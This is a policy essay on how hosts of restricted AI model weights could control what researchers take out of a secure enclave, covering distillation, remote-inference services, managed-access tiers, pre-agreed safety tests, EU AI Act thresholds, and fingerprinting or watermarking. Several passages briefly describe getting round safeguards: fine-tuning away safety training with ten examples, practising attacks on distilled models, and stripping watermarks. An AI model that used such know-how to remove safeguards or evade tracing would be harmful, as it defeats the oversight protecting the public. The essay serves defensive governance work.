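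Large-scale fraud should be much easier to prevent in an enclave, because its operators know every user and can see every query. Recognising distillation from the queries alone would be harder. Anthropic found that each prompt could look harmless, and that the signs of distillation were a huge volume of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities. An honest researcher measuring how well a model solves chemistry problems would produce the same pattern. The reviewer would have to judge from the researcher's project plan whether she needs to take the model's answers out of the enclave or only the scores.

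The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This may suit a commercial service, but in an enclave it would corrupt the results of any honest researcher who was wrongly suspected.

Limits on each user also don't stop someone else from collecting many users' data. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from outside vendors. Researchers publish their data for anyone to use, so nobody would have to buy it. If ten projects each released 100,000 answers from the same restricted model, someone who never applied for access could combine them into a training set of a million.

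## Ways a host of restricted weights could control what researchers take away

A host that worries about strangers pooling published answers could decide to release no answers. Research could continue, because a researcher can run many experiments on a model without taking away any file made from it.

### Keeping the artifact inside

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US service for remote experiments on the internal workings of large models with public weights (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). A researcher writes code on her own computer, for example to switch on three neurons that make a model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Software turns the code into a list of operations and records where each one connects to the model's calculations. The server runs the model with these operations inserted and returns only the values she marked for saving.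 She could also use the software to train an adapter without having a copy of the model's weights.

Remote access helps researchers as well as hosts, because few universities can run the largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internal workings of models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a common test of knowledge, although much better models were available.

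NDIF admits only people whom the model's developer has authorised, and gives them each a copy of the parameters so that one person's changes don't affect another's experiment. The weights are already public, so NDIF doesn't have to keep them secret. A host of restricted weights would also have to check what each researcher saves, because internal activations from about 3,000 words of text could reveal a whole weight matrix.

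NDIF's format should make this easier. The list of operations includes the values to be returned, so a program could inspect the list before the experiment runs. The program could refuse a request to save complete activations but allow one score per prompt. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, let researchers run arbitrary code, which would be much harder to check automatically. As of 2024, NDIF offered no closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, though its developers thought companies could adopt the design without giving up secrecy. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service that uses the same design.

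Keeping an artifact inside the enclave protects the weights, but it doesn't make the artifact harmless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers without access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights compromised its safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. A researcher in an enclave could do the same and read the dangerous answers off the screen. The host can at least see her training data, watch how she uses the fine-tuned model, and delete it.

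This arrangement does little harm to the researcher whose adapter makes a model flag doubtful answers, because anyone testing the adapter has to use the laboratory's server anyway. The laboratory could store the file there, give it a permanent name that she can cite, and load it for any approved researcher. However, people without approval couldn't examine the file, and she would depend on the laboratory to keep an old model running. A laboratory that disliked her paper could retire the model and so make the paper impossible to check.

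### Releasing only findings

The researcher could also leave the adapter on the server and take out only her findings. Her paper might need twelve scores comparing how often the model flagged its wrong answers with and without the adapter, plus a graph and several pages of text. Twelve four-digit scores carry about 160 bits, far too few to rebuild the weights or train a useful student model. The reviewer could count the numbers and read the code that produced them, much as an officer at a US data center does. NDIF can already calculate such measures on its server, which avoids sending large files of activations over the network.

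The text is harder to review, because a sentence explaining how to get around the model's safeguards contains no parameters but might work on the laboratory's public service the same day. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes enclaves for data on dangerous viruses, which raise a similar problem. It suggests adding a biosecurity check to ordinary output checking, to block dangerous genetic sequences, laboratory protocols that someone could carry out, and advice on improving a pathogen. Reviewers could limit releases to statistics and to summaries too general to act on.

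Output checking works when the useful part of a finding can be separated from the dangerous part. A paper can report that an attack succeeded 40% of the time without including the attack. But other researchers then can't check the result unless they also have access to the enclave, and people who maintain similar models can't use the paper to fix their own.

The researcher may also want to publish her training code and examples so that others can recreate the adapter. Publishing these is almost as risky as publishing the adapter, since anyone who has stolen the base model could use them to train it. They are also an imperfect substitute for the adapter, because training involves chance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that what is true of one trained version isn't necessarily true of the next. Someone who repeats her training and gets a worse result won't know whether her paper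 was wrong or the new run was unlucky.

### Sharing with approved recipients

A researcher may want to send her adapter to a second laboratory that has a licensed copy of the base model. The host could allow this on condition that the adapter stays under the base model's terms, just as a health model trained on patients' records can inherit the restrictions on those records.

The most developed proposals for such terms concern biological models. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), controls outside these models have to do most of the safety work, because the models have no notion of a user's intent and can't refuse a request. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), propose four levels of risk. At each level except the lowest, more people can use the model through an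 online service than can have the weights:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

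An institutional email address may be enough at level 2. At level 3, the developer would also confirm the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other links to science. At level 4, it would check the project's funding or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello warn that such checks favour people at established, well-funded institutions, particularly over researchers in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria.

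The licence for a level 2 model would allow sharing only with other legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4 it would forbid all sharing, and the developer might ask users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or host the weights where nobody can download them.

An artifact can be riskier than the model it came from, so inheriting that model's terms isn't always enough. One of Carter and Butchello's examples of level 2 is a general model trained on diverse proteins or genomes and never tested in a laboratory. Their example of level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do. A team could fine-tune the first model on data from such experiments and end up with something close to the second. If the new model kept the original's terms, the team could pass it to anyone with a suitable affiliation. The original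 terms should therefore be a minimum, and a reviewer should assess the artifact's own risk before it goes anywhere.

Bloomfield and colleagues instead sort newly created biological data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and would have no restrictions, while level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Researchers would use data at the top two levels under controls that include an enclave. They could not take out the raw weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous data. For other models, the enclave could require researchers to complete specified safety tests before taking a model out and to agree to use specified safeguards afterwards.

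This rule is easy to apply because a reviewer needs to know only what data went into the model. It assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous property to learn that property, an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge still needs testing. Maiwald and colleagues found that training protein models on mutations in non-viral proteins restored some of the ability that filtering had removed, which suggests that the assumption is only partly true. NTI likewise treats it as an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a much broader range.

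Existing programmes differ in what they let approved researchers keep. Approved users of AlphaFold 3 keep their own copy of the weights. Carter and Butchello report that EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through a service and makes a smaller version openly available to academic researchers. NDIF's users keep whatever values they save. Published terms for government evaluators or outside safety researchers with deeper access to the leading language models are hard to find, so it is unclear whether someone who trains an adapter while testing a model may keep it. *BioTIER* (2026) recommends giving verified scientists access to some biological material that models would refuse to discuss with others, but notes that nobody has systematically introduced the necessary identity checks for AI biosecurity.

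Under this arrangement, the second laboratory would receive the adapter and promise to give it only to people approved to use the base model. This protects against mistakes, such as posting the file with a paper's other materials, but does little to stop an approved person from leaking the file to someone with a stolen base model.

### Clearing the artifact with tests agreed in advance

The laboratory might instead let the adapter circulate freely if it passes certain tests. If the laboratory and the researcher agreed on the tests before she trained the adapter, she would know what to aim for, and the laboratory would find it harder to invent a new objection when it saw her results.

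The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices. It can approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* describes. The manufacturer doesn't have to apply again if it later retrains the device's software as planned and the new version meets the criteria set in advance. The plan doesn't have to predict how retraining will change the software, because the manufacturer tests each version after retraining.

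The laboratory's staff would probably have to run the tests, since the base model can't leave its server, but they shouldn't also decide what counts as passing. This adapter exists because the model states wrong answers confidently, and the laboratory might prefer that few people study the problem. The researcher has the opposite interest because she wants to publish.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules for pathogen data enforced by a neutral body that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. They also want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They note that the National Institutes of Health's committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that researchers have found some decisions arbitrary and difficult or impossible to appeal. A comparable body for restricted weights could set the tests and pass marks, repeat a sample of the tests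 on the laboratory's server, and hear appeals. Some of its staff would need access to the weights, but the body would not need its own copy.

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish a test method from a measurement made with it, which helps to divide the work. Independent experts can establish what a method detects before anyone submits a file, and the laboratory's staff then report the result and its uncertainty for each file. Banks already use this kind of independent validation for their models.

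Suppose the agreed test gives the model 300 dangerous requests with the adapter loaded, and the adapter passes only if none of the answers is harmful. An adapter that led to harmful answers 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If the researcher retrained it and tried again after each failure, the chance that at least one of ten such adapters would pass is about 40%. The laboratory therefore has to count attempts as well as check results, much as the US centers count estimates. It should also publish the method but keep the 300 requests secret, so that nobody can train an adapter to refuse only those.

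A distilled model needs more tests because it works by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people may be able to use models with public weights to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Attackers could practise on a released distilled model without being monitored. The laboratory could test for this by developing attacks on the distilled model and trying them on the restricted one.

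Several events should lead to a new test:

- The researcher retrains or edits the adapter.
- The laboratory changes the base model that the adapter works with.
- Someone steals or publishes the base model's weights.
- Researchers discover a kind of attack or a harmful ability that the original tests didn't cover.

A new test is useful only if the laboratory can act on the result. The laboratory can't recall the adapter file, but it can refuse to load the file. It can't block a merged model or a student model this way, so those should have to pass stricter tests before release.

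### When the law treats a modified model as new

Some changes are too small to justify a new test. European regulators have had to make a similar distinction because the EU's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting how the model works. They have had to decide whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider too.

According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, the European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. It generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning falls below this limit, and that a modifier who exceeds it has to document only the modification. The Commission's interpretation isn't legally binding, but it has guided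 enforcement since August 2026.

Training an adapter would almost never reach the limit. Suppose the restricted model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit of one third is 2 × 10²⁴. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens takes at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A researcher could train more than 300,000 such adapters before their combined computation reached the limit.

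Computation is a poor measure of what an adapter changes. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's ability to predict viral sequences with at most about 0.4% of the original computation, and ten examples were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. The same amount of fine-tuning is also a smaller share of a larger model's original computation, although a small change to a more capable model may be more dangerous. Fixed limits can also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass a compute threshold dating from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

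A host would be mistaken to use the one-third rule to decide which artifacts need a safety review. The rule is meant to spare thousands of small developers from paperwork, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, considers measuring changes in behaviour directly. One method scores the original and modified models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences. If one adapter improves each of four abilities by 6 points and another improves a single ability by 24, the sum is 24 for both. Taking only the largest change would give 6 and 24, which would be more useful to a host worried about one dangerous ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because they want to know whether the model as a whole has changed.

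Either measure could miss an adapter that removes safeguards, since the adapter may make the model more willing to help without making it more capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a model's tendencies to the comparison but leave this for later work. Another of their methods compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer on a multiple-choice test. It can detect differences in how the models answer even when their total scores are the same, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

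Direct measurement takes longer than adding up computation, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also look for quick substitutes, such as the amount of training data. They know of no technique that can limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. A host therefore can't safely exempt adapters below a certain size or training time.

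Other legal categories depend more on what a modification does. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats minor fine-tuning as insubstantial but jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards, as substantial. Under a separate rule in the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, a category that includes some systems used in hiring and education, becomes its provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that using an existing system for a new purpose can make it high-risk. The researcher's adapter would probably be a minor modification in a study of wrong answers, but a company that used it to screen job applicants might take on a provider's duties even if it left the adapter unchanged.

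### Tracing what has left

After a release, a host may want to know who is using the adapter and whether they got it legitimately. The best way to check depends on what the host finds.

The host could mark each recipient's copy of the file so that a leaked copy would identify who received it. Many different pairs of matrices B and A have the same effect, so the host could give each recipient a different pair. But a recipient who knew about the mark could remove it by switching to another equivalent pair, so marking would mainly catch careless recipients.

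If the host finds a complete model in a file, it can subtract its own weights from the model's. If the difference has low rank, the model is almost certainly a merged fine-tune of the host's. If a thief had rearranged the network's internal units to defeat this comparison, the host could try to match them to its own again.

Often the host can only query a service that someone else runs. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, tested whether such a service could be matched to a particular adapter. The tester sends the same inputs to the service and to the unmodified base model, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and summarises the differences as a fingerprint. A classifier then predicts whether two fingerprints come from the same adapter. In the hardest version of the test, the wrong candidates had the same base model, task, adapter type and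 rank, and differed only in that they came from separate training runs.

When set to recognise 95% of true matches, the classifier also wrongly matched 10% of the other pairs. If a host checked 1,000 services and 10 used the stolen adapter, it would correctly flag 9 or 10 and wrongly flag about 99, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false. The experiment had only five test services, so the true error rate could be quite different.

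The method also needs detailed output. It did little better than guessing when the service returned a category without probabilities, and the signal nearly disappeared when models wrote text freely. A chat service that shows only its answers would therefore probably escape detection. The tester must also have the same base model as the service, which a laboratory looking for stolen copies of its own model would already have.

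A student trained on released answers may share no weights with the original, so the host would have to put the mark in the text. It could use a secret key to split the possible next tokens in half at each step, then make the model choose slightly more often from one half. A student trained on enough of this text may learn part of the same preference. Suppose the host collects 10,000 tokens from a suspected student and finds that 52% come from the favoured half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the choices are independent, the probability of getting a result at least this high by chance is about 1 in 30,000. The host could reasonably investigate one suspect on that evidence, but if it tested 100,000 public models, it should expect about three false alarms.

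Paraphrasing the answers before training, or mixing them with other text, would weaken the mark. Bloomfield and colleagues say that keeping a watermark intact through edits is technically difficult. They add that it must be hard to plant as a false flag and must not reduce the quality of the data. The last condition is a particular problem in an enclave, because a researcher who studies the model's confidence needs its real probabilities, and this kind of watermark works by changing them.

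The laboratory could easily add a mark to the researcher's adapter file before sending it to approved recipients, and the mark wouldn't affect her results. The laboratory could also use the fingerprint test if a suspicious service returned probabilities. If the laboratory cleared the adapter for anyone to download, a match would no longer show that someone had broken the rules, but it might still show that a service was running on stolen base weights, because the adapter can't work without them.
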